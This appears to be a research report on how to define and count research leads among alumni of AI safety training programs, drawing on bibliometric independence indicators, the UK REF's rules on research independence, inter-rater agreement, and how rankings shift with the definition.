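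Reviewers don't agree on what independence means either. Schiffbaenker, Haas and Holzinger (2022), in *The gendered nature of independence in the context of research funding*, interviewed reviewers for a prestigious European grant and identified five dimensions of independence in their answers. Only two were directly about the applicant's relationship with the supervisor. Even a perfect measure of distance from a supervisor would therefore miss much of what these reviewers looked for.

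### Putting the program mentor in the supervisor's place

To adapt the indicator to AI safety, an assessor could replace the PhD supervisor with the training program's mentor, who would be easier to identify because programs know whom they assigned. The assessor would collect the alum's papers and forum posts from the start of the program to the end of the observation window, along with the mentor's work from the same period and several years before it. Posts often link to earlier work instead of listing references, so the assessor could use links in place of references to group posts by topic.

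The biggest problem is that the records are short. Suppose an alum has four papers, two of them without the mentor, and has worked on two topics, one of them new. One more paper without the mentor, on another new topic, raises I3 from 0.5 to 0.6 and I4 from 0.5 to 0.67. With the original weights and an unchanged network, the score rises by 0.11. That is nearly as large as the difference between RA and RC, whose records ran from the start of their PhDs to their late thirties. Van den Besselaar and Sandström warn that the topic method does not apply to small sets of papers.

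Waiting longer would help, but independence can take years to appear in a publication record. *Young scientists should be encouraged to stop collaborating with their doctoral advisors* (2022) quotes a study by two Bar-Ilan University researchers, who divided computer scientists into three groups by how soon they stopped working with their advisors. The middle group reduced its collaboration over about five years, so a two-year window would end while many similar people were still making the change. Fellowships are much shorter than PhDs, so alumni may separate from their mentors sooner, but nobody appears to have measured this.

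Large collaborations distort short records even more. If an alum's only publication were a paper with 29 authors including the mentor, everyone in the network would be linked to everyone else. The mentor's centrality and clustering would then both be 1. That centrality suggests complete dependence, but that clustering suggests complete independence, so the two measures would cancel out.

Many alumni also have more than one mentor, because they attended several fellowships or also have a PhD supervisor. RD's two supervisors never wrote together, so the main one looked less central and more clustered, which misleadingly made RD seem more independent. Van den Besselaar and Sandström suggest treating the two as one person. That would work for an alum with two mentors in different areas. But if three mentors all work on interpretability, their combined topics may cover most of the field, and the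 alum would have almost no chance of finding a new topic.

Two years after a program, an alum's research is more likely to depend on a manager than on a former mentor, so the mentor may be the wrong person for the comparison. Van den Besselaar and Sandström propose repeating the calculation for all frequent coauthors from the early career, and an assessor could extend this to current colleagues. This would catch alumni who moved from a mentor's agenda to an employer's. However, a team leader's most frequent coauthor may be a junior researcher they supervise, and the indicator would then make the leader look dependent on that person. The assessor would have to check who is senior before interpreting the score.

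Mentors' authorship habits can also affect comparisons between programs. Suppose mentors in one program sign every paper it produces, while those in another are usually only thanked in the acknowledgments. An alum with two papers from the program and three written later without the mentor would have an I3 of 0.6 in the first program and 1 in the second, even for the same work. Across a cohort, this could make the second program look better at producing independent researchers.

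The indicator is least suitable for people who lead research within an agenda they share with their mentor. An alum might run a team that develops ways to check explanations of neural networks, while the mentor works on breaking networks into parts. Sharkey and colleagues treat these as separate steps with their own open problems, but papers on the two may cite much of the same literature. If the algorithm assigns those papers to one topic, the alum's I4 is zero, and perfect values on the other three measures would give a score of only 0.75, just below RA's.

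AI safety probably has many people like this alum, since funders and employers have often preferred work on a few established directions. A low score is therefore a reason to find out who chose the problem by asking the alum and the mentor, not a reason to remove the alum from the count.

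## How can one tell that others have adopted an agenda?

People have adopted an agenda if they work on it but neither wrote it nor report to its author. This test is stricter than authorship because it requires other people to decide that the agenda deserves their own time or money. A researcher who writes an agenda and runs all the follow-up projects alone doesn't pass. Few alumni of any program will have written an agenda that others adopt. Adoption shows only that an agenda spread, and bad ideas can spread too.

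### Four signs of adoption

| Sign | Data needed | What an assessor could wrongly count |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers publish papers that build on the agenda | Papers that cite it, and their authors' employers and past coauthors | A passing mention in a list of related work |
| A funder names it in a call for proposals | The text of the call and who drafted it | A call drafted by someone who helped develop the agenda |
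| Other groups hire people to work on it | Dated copies of job advertisements | Hiring by the author's own organization |
| Training programs offer projects on it | Project lists with mentors' names | A project that the author mentors |

Papers are the easiest evidence of adoption to find, but someone has to read them to tell whether they use an agenda or only cite it. A citation takes one sentence, while using the agenda's method takes weeks or months, and committing a team to it takes salaries for a year or more. Only using the method or committing a team counts as work on the agenda, so a citation alone isn't adoption. A funder's call for proposals falls between citation and adoption because it offers money for work that nobody has done yet.

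Job advertisements are harder to use, because employers take them down and may not name the agenda at all.

### What is developmental interpretability?

Most interpretability researchers study a model after training, whereas those in developmental interpretability study how its internal structure forms during training. In *Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland (2023) described the aim as detecting, locating, interpreting and preventing the sudden onset of capabilities, especially dangerous ones.

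The agenda is based on singular learning theory, an older branch of mathematics that relates what a model has learned to the geometry of its loss, a measure of its errors. Its main tool, the local learning coefficient, estimates how complex the model effectively is. Roughly, the coefficient is low if many small changes to the model's parameters leave its loss almost unchanged. Two models with the same loss can have different coefficients, so the coefficient can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the loss. A researcher saves copies of a model at intervals during training, estimates the coefficient for each copy and looks for abrupt changes. The researcher then examines the model's internals around those points to find out what formed.

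*Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed the agenda in July 2023, after a summit for people working on singular learning theory and AI alignment. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote it with Stan van Wingerden and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who became research director at Hoogland's nonprofit, Timaeus.

Hoogland was in the same MATS cohort as Marius Hobbhahn. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, he called the program's influence very hard to judge. He thought something like the agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". It isn't clear whether "we" means MATS, the founders or both. If he is right, MATS mainly affected when the agenda appeared. He answered before most of the outside uptake, so his answer is not evidence that MATS helped the agenda spread.

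### Who has taken it up?

At first, the people working on the agenda mostly had ties to its founders. Timaeus listed four early papers that each had Murfet or a Timaeus employee as an author. One coauthor, Jake Mendel, was independent at the time. He could count as an early adopter only if someone who writes a paper with a founder can be an outsider.

Funders began to mention the work in 2025. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, cited Hoogland's work in a call for technical proposals as an example of tracking new internal structure during training. This is a weak sign, because the call linked to hundreds of papers and posts across 21 research areas.

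The UK AI Security Institute went further by offering public money for research that uses the agenda's methods. Its *Learning Theory*, part of the call for the Alignment Project, invites research on whether local learning coefficients can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. It also proposes using susceptibilities, another tool that Timaeus works with, to find out what change in training data would produce a given change in behavior.

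However, the Alignment Forum lists this part of the UK AISI's call under Edmund Lau's name. Lau had been a PhD student at Murfet's university, and the two had co-written a paper on measuring the learning coefficient. The call is therefore better evidence that a contributor brought the agenda to a government funder than that the funder found it independently. The funded projects would be more informative. The UK AISI lists learning theory among its grantees' fields, and an assessor could check whether any funded team without ties to Timaeus is using the coefficient.

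Academic authors have adopted the name "developmental interpretability", but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, uses it for a broad field that includes probing, causal tracing and circuit analysis, none of which requires singular learning theory. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as one of six research orientations and give the local learning coefficient as its classic example. None of the survey's 27 authors is listed as working at Timaeus. They consider the main goal of developmental interpretability to be scientific explanation, and assign predicting and preventing bad behavior to a neighboring approach called Interpretability Across Time. Hoogland's 2023 aims included prevention, so their version of the agenda is narrower than his, while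 Kendiukhov's is broader.

An assessor should search for a specific method as well as the agenda's name. Timaeus has changed how it describes its own work. When it advertised for three research scientists and an engineer in April 2026, it called one of its two main programs "spectroscopy" and told applicants they didn't need in-depth familiarity with singular learning theory. If another group advertised in the same way, a search for the agenda's name would miss it.

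The largest commitment came in June 2026, when researchers from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute's alignment team formed a nonprofit together. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under the nonprofit's original name, Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). An assessor searching for the original name could easily find the wrong organization.

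Resolution plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and lists learning theory among five areas it is excited about. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research, and its division directors report to him. He did not write the agenda and does not report to anyone who did, so his decision to build an organization whose work includes it is good evidence of commitment. It is less clear that he committed new people to it, because the staff who know singular learning theory presumably came mostly from Timaeus, and Resolution is also pursuing several other approaches.

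| Date | Evidence | Level | Independent of Timaeus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Early papers listed by Timaeus | Use | No, apart from some coauthors |
| 2025 | Call by Open Philanthropy | Citation | Apparently |
| 2025 | Learning theory call by the UK AISI | Offer to fund use | Partly, because of Lau |
| August 2025 | Review by Kendiukhov | Citation | Apparently |
| June 2026 | Launch of Resolution | Commitment | Partly, because the founders of Timaeus joined |
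| November 2026 | Survey by Barez and colleagues | Citation | Yes, apart from one shared paper |

Others did take up the agenda. A government funder offered money for work using its methods, and an established research leader brought it into a new organization. There is much less evidence that a team with no connection to the founders has used the method. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in an online review of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work full-time in the wider area, but it names only Hoogland and does not separate Timaeus's staff from everyone else. Hoogland would meet the criterion by mid-2026 if commitment by someone who doesn't report to him is enough, but he might not if the adopters have to be strangers.

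### How independent do adopters have to be?

A rule that excludes everyone who has written a paper with the agenda's authors is too strict. Stella Biderman and Mor Geva were senior advisors on the 2026 survey, and both had co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Hoogland, Murfet and 25 others. The rule would disqualify the survey because of that one paper, although sharing such a long author list is hardly a close tie. In a field this small, the rule would eventually exclude most people able to use the method.

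A more reasonable rule would exclude work that the agenda's authors coauthored, and work by people they employed, supervised or paid at the time. It would ignore shared papers with more than about 10 authors. Lau would remain a difficult case because he helped develop the method, so when he promotes it elsewhere he is partly continuing his own research.

The assessor should record these ties as they were at the time of the work. Until June 2026, a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team who used the local learning coefficient had a different employer from Hoogland. If that person then joined Resolution, only their earlier work should count as outside work.

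### Popularity, delay and unfashionable ideas

Researchers may take up an agenda because its author works somewhere famous or because there is money for it. Fame probably doesn't explain the early interest in developmental interpretability, since Timaeus was a small new nonprofit. Timaeus did promote the agenda, announcing conferences, retreats, hackathons and a list of project ideas. But persuading people to work on a problem is part of leading research, so there is no good reason to discount uptake that resulted from this promotion.

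Money is a bigger problem. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will use a small part of the grant's $108 million base to fund research elsewhere. A group that took this money to work on singular learning theory might share no papers or employer with Hoogland, but his organization would be paying for the work. The rule against counting people whom the authors pay should therefore cover grants from the authors' organizations as well as salaries.

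It also helps to count separate decisions instead of people. Coefficient Giving cited Hoogland's work in a 2025 call and later became Resolution's only funder, so the call and the grant are not two independent endorsements. This evidence doesn't show whether researchers had good reasons to follow the funding, but the criterion requires only that they took up the agenda.

Adoption is also slow. Hoogland finished MATS in early 2023, so a two-year observation window would have closed before the AI Security Institute's call, Kendiukhov's review and the launch of Resolution. It would have included the founding of Timaeus, which fits Kidd's estimate of how soon MATS's best results appear. Outsiders may have had good reasons to wait, since Timaeus did not report scaling its key techniques to models with billions of parameters until its review of 2024. A longer window would catch more adoption, but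 the results for recent cohorts would arrive too late to be much use to the programs.

Credit for an agenda is often shared, and adoption can't show who deserves it. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* says that Hoogland developed the agenda and doesn't mention his three co-authors on the founding post, but its adoption by others is equally good evidence for all four. An assessor should first use contribution statements or the authors' own accounts to work out who chose the agenda's direction, and then credit each of those people if others adopted it. Murfet would probably qualify along with Hoogland, but only Hoogland would add to MATS's total unless the others also attended MATS.

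The most serious problem is that a sound but unfashionable agenda scores zero. Agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of minds and goals, shows how much timing matters. In 2026 Resolution formed a team to continue this research in the spirit of an earlier group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Some members, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, had worked on the subject at the institute for years, so the team partly consists of the same researchers with a new employer. Still, an assessor looking a year earlier would not have found Resolution's commitment to the agenda.

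Practical obstacles can also keep the score low. Barez and colleagues point out that developmental interpretability depends on copies of models saved during training, which are difficult to obtain. A researcher might find the agenda convincing but have no suitable model to study.

It is best to use adoption to add people to a count of leads, but not to remove them. Adoption by outsiders is strong evidence that someone's choice of problem mattered to other people. But an agenda may go unadopted because it is bad, new, expensive to pursue or out of fashion, and none of these shows that its author isn't leading research.

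### Which programs benefit from counting adoption

Older programs do best, because their alumni have had more time to attract followers. Programs whose alumni publish openly and found organizations also have an advantage, since a founder can pay for conferences and staff to spread an agenda. Programs that place people in companies do badly if the work is confidential.

Larger programs also have an advantage, because their alumni can take up one another's agendas after moving to different employers. This is real adoption, but MATS has hundreds of alumni, and a program with 30 has far fewer friendly researchers who might do the same. An assessor could correct for this by separately reporting how many leads had adopters from outside their own program.

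## Can a definition be written that two assessors would apply alike?

Two assessors can apply a definition alike if it depends only on facts they can look up, such as whose name is on a grant. They will disagree more often if it also depends on who chose the research problem, which matters most. British universities have a lot of experience with this difficulty because the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research, requires each participating university to decide which of its researchers are independent.

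In 2021 universities submitted to the REF 81,167 of the 105,667 staff whose contracts made them eligible, according to REF 2021's *Analysis of inclusion for submission, representation in outputs attribution and scoring*. *REF 2029 Town Hall* (Emmett and Piotrowski, 2025) puts the funding that the REF informs at around £2 billion a year.

### One definition and three indicators

REF 2021 defined an independent researcher as someone who "undertakes self-directed research, rather than carrying out another individual's research programme". This is close to the idea of a research lead, because it depends on who directs the work, not who pays for it. Universities applied the definition mainly to staff on research-only contracts, since most staff employed to both teach and do research were presumably independent already.

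The guidance gave three indicators that suited every discipline:

- leading an externally funded research project, or being its principal investigator
- holding a competitive fellowship that requires independence
- leading a research group, or a substantial or specialized part of a project.

Under REF 2021, a single indicator might not be enough to show independence, and nobody was to be counted as independent just for being named on a publication. The European Research Council's test is less strict, because one paper written without the supervisor can satisfy it.

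The funding bodies developed the indicators after feedback on the previous exercise, in 2014. In the REF 2021 Steering Group's *Key decisions*, they expected most postdoctoral assistants on project grants to be ineligible, unless the assistants had significant input into the research design or led a substantial part of the research. They also did not expect the definition to cover research outside a person's contracted duties. In AI safety, that would exclude an engineer who develops a research agenda in the evenings, even if it is entirely her own.

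Assessors should easily agree on who holds a fellowship. Words such as "significant" and "substantial" are much harder to apply consistently, because the guidance doesn't say how much of a project someone has to lead.

### How universities applied the definition

Each university wrote its own code of practice explaining how it would identify independent researchers. The REF 2021 Equality and Diversity Advisory Panel's *Codes of Practice in REF 2021* (2020) reviewed 157 of these codes. Many universities used the official criteria or an amended version of them. A few relied on publications alone and had to change their procedures.

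Imperial College London amended the grant indicator by adding a minimum value, which was ordinarily £50,000. It also accepted fellowships and leadership of a research group or specialized package of work. Bournemouth University required at least one of two indicators: a suitable fellowship, or a role as principal investigator or co-investigator on an externally funded project. It set no minimum value and left out group leadership. Suppose three research associates in engineering each have one possible sign of independence:

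| Invented researcher | Imperial | Bournemouth |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator on a £30,000 external grant | Probably not independent | Independent |
| Co-investigator on a £200,000 external grant | Probably not independent | Independent |
| Head of a research group, without a grant or fellowship | Probably independent | Not independent |

The two universities would disagree about all three, although both started from the same definition. Neither rule is unreasonable. Bournemouth had very few research-only staff, mostly assistants on other people's projects, so it had little need for a detailed rule. Imperial had a large pool of research associates to sort through, and its code stated that it had discretion over how to interpret the guidance.

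Small changes in wording can also affect who counts as independent. The University of Cambridge's *Staff eligibility in REF2021* contrasts independent researchers with people "solely" working under direction on others' programs. By that wording alone, a researcher who spends three days a week on a professor's project and two on her own is independent, because she doesn't work solely under direction. Under the official wording, assessors could judge her independent or not.

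For REF 2029, some universities are using pay grades to help decide which researchers count as independent. The University of Sussex's *Identifying if a contract is included in a UoA's volume measure* treats research-only contracts at grade 9 and above as independent and those at grade 6 and below as not independent. Associate deans assess contracts at grades 7 and 8 individually. Cardiff University presumes that researchers at grade 7 and above are independent and those at grade 6 and below are not, then asks schools to check those at grades 6 and 7 against a list of criteria.

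Using grades makes decisions quick and consistent for most staff, so assessors can concentrate on the middle of the scale, where mistakes are most likely. But it works only if grades reliably reflect what people do. The REF 2021 Equality and Diversity Advisory Panel had earlier praised universities that made their decisions regardless of job title or salary. AI safety could not use grades this way, because many leads work at companies that give nearly all technical staff the same title.

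### How many researchers counted as independent?

The University of Westminster's *Identifying staff with research independence* reports that 23 of the university's 64 research-only staff (36 percent) counted as independent in 2021. The proportion varied widely by age. Seven of the nine people aged 55 to 64 counted as independent, compared with seven of the 20 aged 35 to 44 and at most five of the 21 aged 25 to 34.

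The University of Edinburgh's *Equality Impact Assessment Template* (2025) describes who counted as independent but gives no total, so Edinburgh's rate can't be compared with Westminster's. People aged 30 or under made up 25 percent of Edinburgh's research-only staff but 4 percent of those judged independent. Ethnic minority staff made up 21 percent of research-only staff and 13 percent of those judged independent, while white staff made up 60 percent and 66 percent. White researchers were about 1.8 times as likely as ethnic minority researchers to be judged independent, though roughly a fifth of staff had not disclosed their ethnicity.

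A gap like this could mean that assessors judged similar records differently, or that fewer people in one group had the chance to win grants and lead teams. Imperial College London planned to look for a different procedure if its own was biased, and to refer the matter to its diversity group if the problem was unequal opportunity. An assessor who finds that one training program has far fewer leads than another must also consider whether the gap comes from biased assessment or unequal opportunity.

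According to REF 2021's *REF Director's report* (2023), auditors sampled 2,897 staff, and only one of their queries led to a change in the data. The expert panels also queried a small number of people's independence, without any changes. But the auditors were checking whether universities had evidence for decisions made under their own codes, not whether two universities would reach the same decision about the same person. An audit could therefore have approved the invented researcher with the £30,000 grant as independent at Bournemouth and as not independent at Imperial.

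The REF had a similar problem with a related term, "significant responsibility for research". Many universities also had to identify which of their teaching staff had this responsibility. The REF 2021 Equality and Diversity Advisory Panel found that the share of working time these universities thought appropriate for research ranged from 5 to 30 percent. The director's report recommended that the funding bodies consider a more detailed definition if they wanted the results to be more comparable.

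### What REF 2029 keeps and changes

REF 2029 has kept the 2021 definition of research independence, as its organizers stated when they published the new guidance in January 2025 and as its *Code of Practice guidance* (2025) confirms. A month after the announcement, however, Emmett and Piotrowski presented the definition to universities with an extra word, contrasting self-directed research with "primarily" carrying out someone else's program. A researcher who spends three days a week on a professor's project would not be independent under that wording, but might be if "primarily" were left out.

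Universities still set their own criteria, but Emmett and Piotrowski warned that the funding bodies would probably reject a process that routinely excluded people who met most of the indicators. They also said that independence should persist. At Cardiff University, for example, researchers keep the status unless the requirements of their role change significantly. Anyone counting alumni needs a similar rule for people who lead a project for a year and then return to working on somebody else's.

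The most useful part of the REF for AI safety may be its list of fellowships. REF 2029's *Research fellowships demonstrating research independence* says that funders confirmed which of their schemes require or support independence. The list includes the European Research Council's Starting Grants. An asterisk marks fellowships that support a transition to independence, such as the Medical Research Council's Career Development Awards.

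Two assessors who look up the same fellowship on this list will get the same answer, but they could disagree about the asterisks. One might count people from the first day of a transitional fellowship, and the other only once they are running their own project. The list also isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out schemes that universities fund themselves. Imperial College London included its own list in its code for the 2021 exercise and said that if a funder was listed but a scheme was not, the scheme generally did not show independence by itself. Another university could reasonably have examined each case instead.

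AI safety funders could make a similar list without much work, because they already know which of their awards pay for study and which pay someone to direct a project. Marking the difference would prevent many of the false inclusions under the grant criterion.

### Measuring agreement when leads are rare

The obvious way to test a definition is to have two assessors apply it separately to the same people. Suppose they code 100 alumni of a training program as leads or not leads, with these results:

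| | Second assessor: lead | Second assessor: not a lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: lead | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First assessor: not a lead | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two assessors agree about 90 of the 100 alumni, but most of those 90 are people who obviously aren't leads. Of the 15 alumni whom at least one assessor called a lead, they agree on only five.

Two people choosing names at random would also agree most of the time. Each assessor says yes to 10 percent of alumni and no to 90 percent, so the agreement to expect by chance is

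(0.10 × 0.10) + (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.44, often described as moderate, is too low for deciding which individuals are leads.

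Raw agreement can be high even if one assessor does no work. Suppose the first assessor marks 10 of 100 alumni as leads, and the second marks all 100 as "not a lead" without reviewing them. They agree about 90 people, but chance agreement is also 90 percent, so kappa is zero. If each assessor instead marked 50 alumni as leads and they disagreed about 10 people, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80.

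Comparing only the totals would hide the disagreement in the original example, since both assessors would report 10 leads.

With so few leads, kappa depends heavily on how the assessors classify a handful of people. If the first assessor replaced two of the names that only she had chosen with two that only her colleague had chosen, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.67. It is therefore better to publish the whole table of agreements and disagreements than kappa alone.

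High agreement doesn't make a definition correct. Two assessors who counted everyone with a grant above £50,000 as an independent research lead would have a kappa close to 1 if they used the same records, but both would miss a salaried researcher at an AI company who directs her own research.

### A draft coding sheet

A coding sheet lists what assessors should look for and what they should do when they can't find it. The draft below covers all five criteria and is for assessors who have already fixed an observation window starting at the end of the program.

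| Criterion | Evidence | Threshold for "yes" | Date to record | Code "unknown" if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder's database or award letter | Named principal investigator on a grant that pays for research, not for study | Date of the award | The recipient's name or the purpose is private |
| Position | Staff page, hiring post or a colleague's account | Founded or heads a research group with at least two other members, and helped choose its direction | First day in the role | The title doesn't show what the person does |
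| Supervision | Project lists, or confirmation from an employer or university | At least 12 months in total supervising work on problems the person proposed, excluding roles their own training program gave them | Day the total reaches 12 months | The employer doesn't disclose who supervises whom |
| Authorship | Paper or forum post, with a contribution statement or the authors' own accounts | Helped decide the direction of an agenda that at least two later projects work on | Start of the second project | Nobody can establish who decided the direction |
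| Adoption | Papers, project lists or job advertisements | An outside group uses the agenda's methods or assigns staff to it, without the author's money or coauthorship | First outside use | The agenda or the work based on it is confidential |

Assessors should code "no" only after they have searched all the listed evidence and found enough to rule the person out. Otherwise, programs whose alumni do confidential work will appear to have fewer leads than they do. If 10 of 100 alumni meet a criterion, 70 don't and 20 are unknown, the program should report a range of 10 to 30 percent, not 10 percent.

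Who has to supply the evidence also matters. At Loughborough University, associate deans identify independent researchers twice a year, using grant information and their knowledge of their schools. In 2026 the university told staff to assume they had not been identified if they received no email by August 19. This is practical for a university's records, but a count of alumni that treated missing evidence as a "no" would mostly measure which alumni were easy to find.

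The assessors will probably agree most often about grants, because the date and recipient are on record. They will disagree most about whether someone helped choose a team's direction. To reduce that disagreement, they should ask everyone, in the same words, whether the person could have dropped the project without a superior's permission.

The sheet needs a trial before anyone relies on it. Two assessors could first code about 30 alumni, including many borderline cases to reveal unclear instructions, and rewrite the instructions wherever they disagree. They should then separately code a new random sample and publish the results. The first sample would give a poor estimate of kappa because it would contain far more possible leads than a normal cohort.

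Hiding which program each person attended would also help. The REF 2021 Equality and Diversity Advisory Panel considered it good practice for universities to anonymize researchers' forms before assessing them. Anonymizing would be only partly effective in AI safety, because an assessor who knows the field will recognize many of the people, but it is still worth doing for the less famous ones.

Alumni should be able to correct mistakes as well. Both Imperial College London and Loughborough University let researchers appeal if they think the university wrongly excluded or included them. An alum whom the assessors missed has much more reason to appeal than one they wrongly counted. Appeals will therefore tend to raise the count, especially for programs that help their alumni appeal, unless the assessors also recheck a random sample of the people they counted.

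### What happens when funding depends on the answer

A definition that works well in a trial may work badly once money depends on it. Emmett and Piotrowski acknowledged that the REF "inevitably drives behaviour" because it is connected to funding, and the REF's history includes several examples.

In 2014, assessment panels were concerned about academics who had joined a British university on a part-time contract but had little apparent connection with it. Many had their main posts overseas. For the next exercise, the organizers required a substantive research connection and, for most people on the smallest eligible contracts, a short statement explaining it. This mostly solved the problem, according to REF 2021. But panels still raised 20 queries about such connections, 13 of which led to changes in the data. That is a much higher proportion than in the random audit, presumably because the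 panels queried only cases that looked suspicious.

REF 2021 also gave universities an incentive to appoint staff just before a particular day, because it counted only those employed on that day. REF 2029 will average the figures over two academic years to remove this incentive. But Wonkhe, a higher education website, has pointed out that universities can still benefit from adjusting whom and what they submit.

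Closing one loophole can open another. The funding bodies for REF 2021 considered excluding the publications of staff whom universities had made redundant, partly to discourage game-playing. Universities usually treat researchers as redundant when a fixed-term contract of more than two years ends, so the rule could have discouraged universities from hiring researchers on such contracts. An exception for fixed-term staff could have encouraged universities to move more people onto insecure contracts. The Steering Group decided to allow the publications.

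Universities at least have a reason not to inflate their count. In 2021 they had to submit an average of 2.5 publications or other outputs for each full-time researcher they included, so adding someone with little good work could lower their scores. A training program paid by its number of leads would have no such restraint, because each additional lead would help it and a false inclusion wouldn't hurt it unless someone noticed.

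Much of the response would change records without changing what anyone does. A senior researcher could let a former fellow be the named investigator on a grant. Friends could register a small organization and call themselves its founders, and employers could give out the title "head of research" more freely. Alumni could publish agendas and agree to work on one another's. Programs could also appoint their own alumni as mentors, though the draft sheet already discounts such appointments.

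More worryingly, programs could steer people toward roles that fit the rule. If the rule favored grant holders, a program might encourage a talented fellow to start a nonprofit when she would do better research at a company. The rule would then have made the field slightly worse, even though nobody had misreported anything.

Programs could also improve their figures a lot by admitting different people. Suppose a program admits 20 experienced researchers, eight of whom would have become leads anyway, and its training turns one more into a lead, so it reports nine. Another program admits 20 beginners, only one of whom would have become a lead without help, and its training turns four more into leads, so it reports five. A funder that paid for each reported lead would give the first program almost twice as much, although the second produced four times as many additional leads. A more precise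 definition wouldn't fix this, because both programs counted correctly.

A precise definition can even be easier to game. If it sets a funding minimum of £50,000, an applicant who needs £45,000 has a reason to ask for a little more. A panel that reads each person's work and asks who had the ideas is harder to fool, but its members will agree less often. The best compromise is probably to use exact rules to find candidates and then examine a random sample of them closely, without telling programs in advance who is in the sample.

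It would also help to keep the count out of decisions about individuals. Imperial College London promised not to use its REF judgments of independence for promotion, pay or contract extensions. The University of Edinburgh made a similar promise about careers and barred heads of schools from coordinating its submissions, so that the people most responsible for promotions would not see who had contributed what. Researchers then had less reason to care which category they were in. AI safety funders could likewise use the count only to learn which kinds of training work, and judge applications from alumni on the proposed research.

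## How do the counts and rankings of programs change with the definition?

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of AI safety programs by how many research leads they produce. Such a ranking could depend heavily on the definition of a research lead. In an invented example, each of three programs comes first under one definition and last under another, even though their alumni stay the same.

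### What the existing rankings measure

Existing rankings mostly reflect how hard programs are to get into. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) has a grid that sorts programs into stages by how ready an applicant should be. MATS, PIBBSS and the Anthropic Fellows program are in the top stage, with SPAR, ERA, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp one stage below. The author filled in the grid with an AI model's help and called it "somewhat vibes based". *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) uses levels based largely on format and selectivity. It puts ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp, one level below SPAR, while the grid puts them in the same stage.

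Ranking programs by usefulness gives yet another order. AI Safety Camp reports that it ranked first for average usefulness in a survey by Daniel Filan, although it is in the middle of the grid.

Selective programs probably do produce more leads per participant, but at least partly because they admit people with stronger records.

The programs' own figures aren't comparable, because they count different things. MATS reports the share of alumni who have founded something. AI Safety Camp counts organizations instead of people, and says its alumni have founded 10. Pivotal says "a handful" of its 129 alumni have founded organizations and names three of these. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, estimates that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, but doesn't estimate how many of those lead research.

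### Three invented programs

Suppose program A has 200 alumni, program B has 40 and program C has 60. An assessor applies the five criteria separately to all 300 people and gets these results:

| Criterion | A (200 alumni) | B (40 alumni) | C (60 alumni) | First by count | First by rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 6 (3.0%) | 6 (15.0%) | 3 (5.0%) | A and B | B |
| Position | 12 (6.0%) | 2 (5.0%) | 9 (15.0%) | A | C |
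| Supervision | 30 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 6 (10.0%) | A | A |
| Authorship | 8 (4.0%) | 4 (10.0%) | 1 (1.7%) | A | B |
| Adoption | 4 (2.0%) | 2 (5.0%) | 0 (0.0%) | A | B |

By count, A is first or tied for first on all five criteria, mainly because it has trained two-thirds of the alumni. By rate, A is first only on supervision and last on grants. B has the highest rates on grants and both agenda criteria but the lowest on founding or heading a team, where C is first.

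These could be ordinary programs. B might recruit academics, who need grants and like to publish agendas. C might help people start organizations, and A might send many of its alumni to mentor in other programs. Each could truthfully advertise the highest rate of research leads by choosing the criterion on which it ranks first.

Counts are more relevant to how many leads the field has gained, and rates to how likely a participant is to become one. A funder deciding which program to expand also needs the cost. Kidd told donors that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. That would be $408,000 per founder if 10 percent of additional fellows founded an organization or team, and $816,000 if 5 percent did. A remote program with a much lower rate could still be cheaper per lead. The funder would also need to know how many of the leads would have become leads without the program.

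### Combining the criteria

The assessor could avoid choosing one criterion by counting everyone who meets at least one of the five, or at least two.

| Rule | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one criterion | 38 (19.0%) | 9 (22.5%) | 12 (20.0%) | 59 |
| At least two criteria | 14 (7.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 5 (8.3%) | 24 |

Requiring a second criterion reduces the total number of leads by about 60 percent. Program A loses 24 of its 38 leads, B loses four of nine, and C loses seven of 12. At most eight of A's 38 leads don't supervise anyone, so at least 16 of the 24 it loses had qualified only by supervising.

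The programs rank in the same order by rate under both rules, with B first and A last, but their rates are very close under the looser rule. If one of B's nine leads did not qualify, B would tie with C at 20 percent.

The looser rule also counts anyone wrongly judged to meet a single criterion, such as a person whose stipend the assessor mistook for a research grant. The stricter rule excludes many of these people, but it also excludes real leads who have only one kind of evidence. Neither rule counts a researcher who directs confidential work on a company salary and meets none of the five criteria.

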